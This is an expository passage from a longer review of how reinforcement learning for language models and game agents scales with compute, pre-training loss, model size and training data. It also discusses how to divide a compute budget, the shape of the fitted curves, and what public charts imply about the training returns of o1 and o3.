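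Most of the scores behind the correlation of 0.99 are extrapolations. Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run and read the score off that line at the reference compute of 10^20 FLOPs. A run had at most 5,000 steps, with 2,048 attempts per step and up to 3,072 tokens of output per attempt. At their estimate of ten operations per parameter per token, even the model with 200 million parameters could not have used that much compute.

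Their tests on held-out runs are more convincing. They left out one run at a time, refitted f and g to the other 35, and predicted the missing run's scores. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss, and 1.9 when they also had to predict the loss from N and T. When they left out every run of the 680-million-parameter model, the error for that size rose to 4.8 points. Forecasts for still larger models could easily be less accurate.

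The law predicts differences between models much better than it predicts a single model's progress. When it used predicted losses, it was less accurate than a flat line at the run's own average score in at least half of the runs. Shen and colleagues argue that some runs hardly improved, so an error of two or three points was large relative to the variation in scores. But a developer deciding whether to extend a run needs to predict these small changes.

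The slope is also harder to interpret than the level. Its correlation with the logarithm of pre-training tokens was 0.84, but on the easiest puzzles the largest models had small slopes because they were already near their limit. If learning curves are S-shaped, as Shen and colleagues assume, they are steepest in the middle. A better-trained model could then have a steeper slope on hard puzzles because it is further along the same kind of curve, not because more pre-training made it learn faster.

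### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can pre-train for longer or start reinforcement learning sooner. Shen and colleagues compared these choices at each total budget. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pre-training, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for weak pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Under the joint law, the best share also rises with model size, from about 20% of the compute at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Small departures from the best split barely change the predicted score.

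In the fitted curves, reinforcement learning's share grows because the gain per tenfold increase in pre-training compute shrinks as the loss approaches its floor of 0.412, while the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute grows. Near a loss of 0.50, pass@1 rises at a rate of about 14 points per tenfold increase in pre-training compute and 4 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The gain from one more FLOP is proportional to this rate divided by the compute already spent on that stage. The two stages therefore offer equal gains per FLOP when their budgets are in the ratio 14 to 4, which gives reinforcement learning about 22% of the compute. Near a loss of 0.45, the rates are about 11 and 5.5 points, and the share is 33%.

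*Equal gains* fails in this experiment. By the chess loss law, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 takes roughly 30 times as much pre-training compute, and it raises pass@1 after 10^20 FLOPs of reinforcement learning by 19 points. Using 30 times as much reinforcement learning compute on the same starting model adds less than 6 points. Reinforcement learning still deserves a substantial share of the compute budget because, while it uses less compute than pre-training, a tenfold increase in it adds less to the total than a tenfold increase in pre-training.

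The results differ when a model is allowed 16 attempts (pass@16). Reinforcement learning improved pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, so more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning so depends on whether users need one reliable answer or can check several.

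### What happened to individual moves

In chess, Shen and colleagues could also see which moves reinforcement learning made more likely. This is relevant to the dispute about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model already does. They sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model and calculated the average probability the model gave to each legal move.

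Uniform sharpening would raise every probability to the same power and then rescale them to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the best-fitting power accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On harder ones, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pre-trained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Reinforcement learning eventually made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move remained likely. This mixture of gains and losses helps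 explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 did not.

However, the model may still find a move that it plays less than 5% of the time. At 4%, it would play the move at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to find moves it could never have found before. The models also didn't learn to look much further ahead. Their written-out continuations covered more alternatives and contained better moves, but the longest ones did not get longer.

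### From chess to mathematics

Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical text, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, checkpoints with lower loss had higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and the relationship tightened with more reinforcement learning. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training tokens.

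This makes the result less likely to be specific to chess, but it is a weaker test than the chess runs because those include models of different sizes. Here, all 14 checkpoints came from one training run of one model, so loss fell as the number of tokens rose. Anything else that improves steadily during pre-training would have predicted the results about as well.

In both experiments, the researchers measured the loss on data closely related to the final task. A general language model's loss is an average over much more varied text, so it may predict performance less well. All the chess models also shared a data source and fine-tuning procedure. Shen and colleagues had meant to adapt the models' position encoding to longer sequences during fine-tuning, but by mistake the change was not in effect. Correcting this helped small models most, so the experiment may overstate their disadvantage.

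The straight line in log C_RL must eventually bend, since pass@1 can't exceed 100%, and it may bend much earlier. Only the 20-million-parameter runs came close enough to levelling off for an S-shaped curve to give a usable estimate of their limits. On a wider set of puzzles, those limits ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pre-training loss had higher limits.

Chess puzzles also leave out much of what agents do. The model receives the opponent's replies as it plays, but it uses no tools, and it never has to recover from a mistake because a mistake ends the attempt. A coding agent that runs a test, reads an error message and tries again needs abilities that this experiment did not measure.

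### When the training data change

The joint law has no term for what the pre-training tokens contain. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much this matters. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. They then tried pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same tokens and, separately, keeping the original size but adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning.

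The larger model scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model did. The extra mathematical text substantially increased the gain, although it added only 20% to the training data and took far less compute than quadrupling the model. The coefficients from chess imply that quadrupling N should steepen the slope more than adding 20% to T. Those coefficients may not hold for text, but the comparison suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

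This is only partly a counterexample to predicting performance from pre-training loss. The larger model ended up better than the original one, as its lower expected loss would suggest, but a single loss figure could miss how much each model would improve. Loss on mathematical text might have predicted the gains better than average loss over the whole mixture, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare their models on it.

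Other evidence on the data mixture is less direct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same GRPO recipe greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that concentrates on curated mathematics, science and code. Loss could not easily have predicted this outcome, since the two model families use different tokenizers and their per-token losses are not directly comparable. But Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mid-training.

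*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier training on coding agents. It compares a model with a copy that received 100 billion tokens of mid-training. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and 20 steps of reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the mid-trained copy scored 63.2% before reinforcement learning and 63.0% after it, while the other model scored 61.2% and 60.4%. Neither model improved during those 20 steps, which the paper describes as too few to measure a gain. The mid-trained copy kept its lead through the start of reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show that mid-training made the later learning faster.

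One checkpoint's lead over another can grow during reinforcement learning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning on three benchmarks to checkpoints trained by different methods. Some had only imitated demonstrations, while others had also learned from the results of their own actions, without rewards. The second group generally finished higher. The gap grew in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and narrowed in some other cases, but never reversed.

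### Starting early and training too long

The chess experiments favour long pre-training before reinforcement learning, at least when compute is scarce, but Bansal and colleagues found that much shorter pre-training can be enough. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for the model's size, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K's school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

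The 18% figure comes only from runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. Runs from the same checkpoint have the same pre-training loss, so loss can't predict which will succeed. The seed should matter less at later checkpoints, which more often produce correct answers to learn from. On the harder MATH problems, starting early was less effective until Bansal and colleagues added the extra mathematical text.

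Pre-training can apparently also go on too long. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. This reversal did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

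They traced the problem to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pre-training continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. More pre-training therefore improves the model but also increases the damage from later weight changes, and at some point the added damage can exceed the improvement. Smaller changes delay that point, though they may also limit how much the model learns.

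Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that pre-training loss can also be a poor predictor of performance after fine-tuning when models have the same size and data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 140 tokens per parameter with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks. The usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, yet both models performed noticeably better after fine-tuning.

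The gap of almost 0.1 nats is large. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, training a model of this size on less than a third of the data would raise its loss by a similar amount. A developer who chose the setting by loss alone would have picked a worse starting point. Across the whole study, lower loss still tended to go with better results, but most groups of models had exceptions.

Neither study used reinforcement learning, which may damage existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered average scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. If reinforcement learning is generally less damaging, the reversal that Springer and colleagues found should be weaker or appear later with it. The chess study offers some support for this, since the estimated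 limits of its smallest models tended to rise with the number of pre-training tokens per parameter.

Reversals with reinforcement learning do occur elsewhere. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the earlier robot checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning, although another checkpoint had lower error on held-out demonstrations. Repeated supervised training can also make reinforcement learning unstable in language models. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through its fine-tuning data. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and the length of the model's attempts.

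Pass@k has an advantage over loss when the data mixture changes, because it measures performance on the task itself. Bansal and colleagues found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, including on MATH, where they compared models with different sizes and data. But forecasters can measure pass@k only after a model is trained, whereas they can use a scaling law to predict its loss beforehand. The two measures may be linked. Shen and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, an exponential curve in loss explained 89% of the variation in their models' pass@16. A forecaster could predict loss from compute and then use such a curve to predict pass@k, but would have to refit the curve whenever the data mixture changed.

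## How language models improve as reinforcement learning compute grows

The straight line that Shen and colleagues fitted to their chess models must eventually bend. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary language models long enough to see where the improvement levels off. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). A single run used 100,000, the same number that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero on slower chips.

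### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. After supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, the model went repeatedly through about 52,000 problems, usually making 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. Every 100 updates, Khatri and colleagues measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out from the same collection. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

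R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is where the curve starts. A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times the compute if B is 1, and about 10 times if B is 1.92.

For the team's standard recipe, ScaleRL, B was 1.92, A was 61.0% and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With an assumed R₀ of 30%, the possible gain is 31 points. At 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542/8,000)^1.92 is 0.111, so the run has achieved 1/1.111, or 90%, of that gain and the pass rate is 57.9%. At 16,000 GPU-hours, it has achieved 97% of the gain and the pass rate is 60.1%, so doubling the compute adds about 2 points.

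When compute is far above C_mid, the formula simplifies to R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The failure rate, 1 − R, is then a power law in compute plus a constant, just like pre-training loss. This constant is 1 − A, or 39%, and it describes one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe. Khatri and colleagues lowered it by changing the recipe, whereas no model can remove the constant E in a loss law, which is the unpredictability of the text. Fewer than 39% of the problems are beyond the model, because the average failure rate also includes problems that the model solves only some of the time.

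The exponents look very different too. At an exponent of 1.92, ten times the compute would remove about 99% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, while in pre-training it removes about a third of the reducible loss. But the pre-training figure applies when the model and dataset grow with the budget, while the sigmoid applies when both are fixed, so the difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better use of compute. A single reinforcement learning run makes most of its gain quickly and then levels off.

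### Forecasting the rest of a run

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and comparing its prediction with the rest of the run. The table lists three such tests. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves and do not depend on R₀.

| Run | GPU-hours used for the fit | GPU-hours at the end | Share of total gain made by the end of the fit | Share made by the end of the run |
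|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Same model, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

The runs closely followed the predictions, but this test was easier than it sounds. If the longest run started from 30%, its last 50,000 GPU-hours added less than 2 points. The ceilings of three identical runs of the standard recipe varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have come close. The tests are good evidence that a stable run levels off where the sigmoid predicts, but much weaker evidence that the ceiling can be predicted before the run starts to level off.

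The choice of formula still mattered. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to data from the longest run, using the stretch between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run leveled off near 65%.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

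Two recipes can differ in their performance ceiling, in how quickly they approach it, or in both, so a recipe that performs better early in training can perform worse later. The next table lists the fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL.

| Version | Ceiling A | C_mid in GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8 attempts per problem, same total batch | 58.5% | 2,542 | 2.44 |
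| 32 attempts per problem, same total batch | 59.5% | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by more than the 2 points that Khatri and colleagues allow for random variation. But each needed more than four times as much compute to reach half of its gain. A developer who compared them with the standard recipe after 3,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both. Changing the number of attempts per problem had little effect as long as the total batch size stayed the same.

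Scout had the highest ceiling and overtook the smaller model's best result using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. It activates 17 billion parameters for each token, drawn from a much larger network. The two models also differ in design, so size may not fully explain the gap.

Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect. In these experiments, one group of processors generated the attempts and another updated the model, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Calculating the final layer more precisely on both raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. The update formula also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, ignores some tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the model generated them. CISPO, which keeps those tokens but caps their influence, had a substantially higher ceiling.

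Other changes, such as normalising the advantages differently or penalising long answers, mainly affected speed. The paper is inconsistent about a few of them. Its abstract says the choice of training problems affects only speed, but in the experiments the ceiling rose when the team stopped reusing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The abstract also says the method of coordinating the two groups of processors affects speed, while an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that change the ceiling.

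Part of the confusion may come from how the choices interact. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, then undid them one at a time. Every version had a ceiling within about 2 points of the others, even the ones without CISPO or the more precise final layer. Several earlier recipes had also become unstable. A GRPO recipe broke down after 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers ran past the length limit. A low fitted ceiling can therefore reflect a flaw in the training method rather than the limit of what the model could learn.

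### A straight line or a sigmoid

Most developers stop well before their runs level off. Shen and colleagues point out that such a run can't reliably show where the ceiling is, so they replaced the sigmoid with the straight line that best approximates it over a short range. Around the midpoint, this gives

share of total gain ≈ 1/2 + (B/4) · ln(C/C_mid)

With B at 1.92, the line and the sigmoid are hard to tell apart over one doubling of compute from C_mid but very different after two. At twice C_mid, the line gives a share of 83% and the sigmoid gives 79%. At four times C_mid, the sigmoid gives 93%, while the line gives 117%, which is impossible.

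Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line growth of this kind in a commercial model. Both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose too. The growth in pass@16 contrasts with the flat or falling results of Yue and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, although they also tested on problems outside the training set. The announcement gives few details of the experiment, so it is hard to know how much of the curve Meta observed.

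Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates and then continued training until update 350, which took nearly twice the compute of the fitted part.

Both formulas, the straight line and the sigmoid, fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted more closely. A forecaster therefore can't use a near-perfect early fit to choose the formula for the rest of a run. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning, where scores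 moved irregularly.

The team also explains why both shapes appear. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes successful strategies more likely. Let p be the total probability of the strategies that work. With one training problem, and with equal probabilities among the strategies that work and among those that don't, p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Growth is 28 times slower at 5% or 95% than at 50%, because successful strategies are seldom tried and rewarded when p is low, and p has little room to grow when it is high. Either formula approximates this growth with an error below 1% over any stretch in which p rises by at most 30 percentage points. The proof covers only such stretches, so it doesn't guarantee that a fitted ceiling is correct.

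Some evidence suggests that training shifts the choice of strategy. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

Pre-training laws reach much further than reinforcement learning forecasts for language models. Zheng and colleagues describe the pre-training loss laws as holding over several orders of magnitude of compute. For their longest reinforcement learning run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to data spanning a factor of about 33 in compute. Reinforcement learning forecasts for language models reach at most about three times beyond the fitted data, whereas Zheng and colleagues' forecasts for game-playing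 agents reached a hundred times beyond theirs. A developer can forecast the loss of a large pre-training run from runs that use a tiny fraction of its compute, but a forecast based on the first half of a reinforcement learning run requires half of that run's compute.

### What a larger model gains

The sigmoid needs a new fit for every model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a formula that covers different sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The failure rate L, which they call the test loss, followed

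log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

This is a power law in compute C, with an exponent k and a starting level E that depend on the number of parameters N. The exponent grows with size towards a maximum:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum exponent, and a model with 3N₀ has three quarters of it. In the experiments, the gains in k became noticeably smaller above 32 billion parameters. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would improve. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model.

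With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could make more updates. Among the smaller models, larger ones were consistently better. This partly agrees with Khatri and colleagues, who also found that the larger model did better for its compute. In their sigmoid, much of this advantage appears as a higher ceiling. Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling, so all of the advantage must appear in the starting level and the speed of improvement.

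A formula without a ceiling predicts that the failure rate will eventually fall to zero. The power law that Khatri and colleagues tried also made this mistake on their longest run. Tan and colleagues describe a nearly constant exponent "during the rapid performance ascent", and their formula is probably best understood as describing that stage. It is still useful for choosing a model size when the budget is too small to reach the ceiling.

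Tan and colleagues also tested how many different problems a model needs. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and repeated smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting.

### Problems, attempts and updates

A budget of about a million attempts can pay for 4,096 updates with 8 attempts at each of 32 problems. It can also pay for 64 updates with 512 attempts at each of the same number of problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write this budget as

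C = B_p · n · M

where B_p is the number of problems per update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to divide it, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

With small compute budgets, few attempts per problem (n) and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best n rose and then levelled off. Runs with a small n improved faster at first but stopped improving sooner than runs with a large n. On easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best n levelled off at about 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n levelled off at 256, and runs with 512 attempts overfitted.

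The best n was lower on hard problems, where the initial pass rate was at most about 6%. A larger n gives the model more chances to find a rare success, but much of the budget then goes to problems that it never solves. A smaller n leaves more updates for the problems where it already has some success.

Extra attempts mainly helped the model answer easy problems correctly every time, while on hard problems they helped it solve more of the problems at least once. A developer who cares about reliability should therefore choose a different n from one who can check many answers.

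In theory, making more updates is better than making more attempts on a simple problem where each choice can be learned separately. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the different result in language models to interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. For the same compute, a larger n spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

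The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of attempts per problem, n. On easy problems, varying the number of problems changed the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for n. On hard problems, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues found that changing how a fixed batch was split between problems and attempts had almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, a small part of the range in the *IsoCompute Playbook*.

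These allocation rules transfer less well than the Chinchilla rule. The best n levelled off at different points for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it also changed with problem difficulty. The settings that kept training stable on easy problems made it unstable on hard ones. A developer can expect the best n to grow with the budget but has to measure by how much.

### Problems unlike the training set

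The clean curves come mostly from test problems that resemble the training problems. Khatri and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues all fitted their formulas to held-out problems from the same collections they trained on. Pre-training researchers do the same when they measure loss on held-out text, but that text covers a far wider range of subjects than a collection of mathematics problems does.

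Khatri and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores generally rose with the held-out pass rate. With small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. They also trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and the sigmoid predicted its progress in both. That experiment doesn't test transfer, because both subjects were in the training set.

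Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics transferred little to other subjects. It steadily improved results on four other mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to competitions, but it barely helped with programming or science questions, and larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles. For such tasks, more mathematics training may reduce performance rather than just improve it more slowly.

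Even whether training raises or lowers a score can be hard to predict. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same mathematics training, many scores outside mathematics rose for one model and fell for the other. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, the training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On mathematics benchmarks, pass@1024 fell more often than it rose. Adding the 5,000 programming problems reversed the effect on pass@1024 in CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

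Narrow training can cause similar trouble within one subject. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, training only on hard mathematics problems made the model much worse at easier ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

### Environments, tasks and attempts

Total compute describes training even less completely for agents. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same number of tokens and FLOPs. The models' success rates differed by 14 percentage points because their training data had different mixes of environments, tasks and attempts.

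For a coding agent, the environment might be a software project with its tools and tests, the task might be to fix a bug, and a trajectory would be one attempt at fixing it. In pre-training, another billion tokens usually means more text that the model hasn't seen. In agent training, the extra tokens can come from new projects, new bugs in old projects, or more attempts at the same bugs, and a single token count doesn't distinguish between these sources.

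To separate the effects of environments, tasks and attempts per task, He and colleagues varied the number of one over a 32-fold range while holding the other two at high levels. They defined loss as −log of the success rate on held-out tests and fitted it with a power law plus a constant. On mathematics and programming problems that the agent solved with a Python interpreter, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per task. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the loss from having too few of them. The corresponding figures were 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

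Extra training did not bias the comparison. When He and colleagues added environments or tasks, they spread the same two million attempts over more of them, so the amount of training hardly changed. Only the runs with more attempts per task used more tokens, and correcting for this lowered the exponent for attempts to 0.07 or 0.08. Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts last in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain they tested. They claim that this order is general, but not that the exact values are.

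Environments can vary in two ways, however. A new *world* is a different software project, website or app, while a new *structure* changes the tools, the rules or the test for success.

| What increases | Exponent | Share of the related loss removed by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Different worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Different structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
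| New content in an otherwise unchanged environment | 0.07 | 5% |

Most of the benefit of adding environments comes from adding new worlds. A test by He and colleagues on software tasks compared 64 structures in a single project with 8 structures in each of 8 projects. The total number of environments was the same, but success on unfamiliar projects was 18.0% with one project and 26.1% with eight. The Python experiments used only one world, so their exponent of 0.41 measures only the effect of varying the structure.

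The benefits of adding tasks and adding environments also depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. An agent that practises thousands of tasks on one website may learn that website very well without learning how to use others.

The benefit of variety presumably depends on what the agent has to do after training. He and colleagues tested software agents on projects, and app-using agents on apps, that were absent from training. Agents trained in many environments have an advantage on such tests. A company that needs an agent for a single internal system might gain more from extra tasks in that system. But the order was the same for web agents, which were tested with new tasks on familiar sites, so unfamiliar environments can't be the whole explanation.

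The result for tasks seems to conflict with that of Tan and colleagues, who found that repeating each problem 25 times did no significant harm. He and colleagues also kept the number of attempts fixed, but found that more distinct tasks helped. The difference may come from the tests, since Tan and colleagues measured this on problems from the training collection. The agents also used tools, and the smallest sets of tasks may not have been comparable.

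He et al. used their exponents to derive a rule for dividing a compute budget. As compute C grows, the number of environments should grow as C^0.34, tasks as C^0.27, attempts per task as C^0.13 and model size as C^0.26. They fitted the rule to small budgets, then tested it on a larger model with four times the largest of those budgets. The predicted success rate was 51.7% and the actual rate was 51.3%. Putting nearly all the budget into attempts gave 42.9%, and a rule modelled on Chinchilla gave 47.3%.

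This is decent evidence for that mixture, but the growth rates don't follow from the printed formulas. When losses are added together, as they are here, a resource with a larger exponent reaches diminishing returns sooner, so its best amount should grow more slowly. The Chinchilla formula has the same property. With the printed costs, environments should grow only as the 0.79 power of attempts per task, but the rule makes them grow much faster. The comparison with the attempts-only approach also favors the rule, because that approach also kept the model small.

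The choice also depends on price. He and colleagues estimate that generating an environment costs $4.10, about 23 times as much as a task, while an attempt costs about 2 cents. Since new structures and new tasks have similar exponents, tasks are usually the better buy. New worlds are the best buy up to roughly $40 each, but a real software project with working tests plausibly costs more than that to prepare. Generated environments can fill some of the gap. In their experiments, these did no serious harm until they outnumbered real ones by about 9 to 1. The threshold was about 3 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for attempts.

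## What more reinforcement learning has bought in released models

Researchers who publish scaling experiments control their models' training, so they can change one thing at a time. The leading commercial models have had much more reinforcement learning than the models in these experiments, but their developers disclose little about it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (revised November 2025), Ord used a few charts the companies had made public to try to estimate the returns to this training.

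### Two slopes for o1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement included two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against *inference compute*, which the model uses each time it answers a question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. OpenAI first left the numbers off these axes, but a later version of the graphs gives them in relative terms.

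Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

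That figure depends on the shape of the curve. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Ord takes the points to be the middle of an S-curve. On a standard S-curve (the logistic), each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four (from 1:2 to about 2:1), and going from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16 (from 1:4 to 4:1). Reinforcement learning needs 100 times the compute for each factor of four, so it needs 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute for a factor of 16. If accuracy instead rose in a straight line, by 33 points for each hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times the compute.

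A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 in April 2025 supports this slope. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten on the compute axis, the first three from o1's training and the last from o3's. The presenters did not explain exactly what the axis measured. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that it almost certainly measured reinforcement learning compute alone, because the weakest version of o1 on the chart already scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely for a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute.

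Ord also compared models at equal accuracy. o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens, so ten times the reinforcement learning had about the same effect as three times the inference, as the two slopes predict. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning, so this comparison is not a test of the ratio, though it would fit if GPT-5 had ten times as much as o3.

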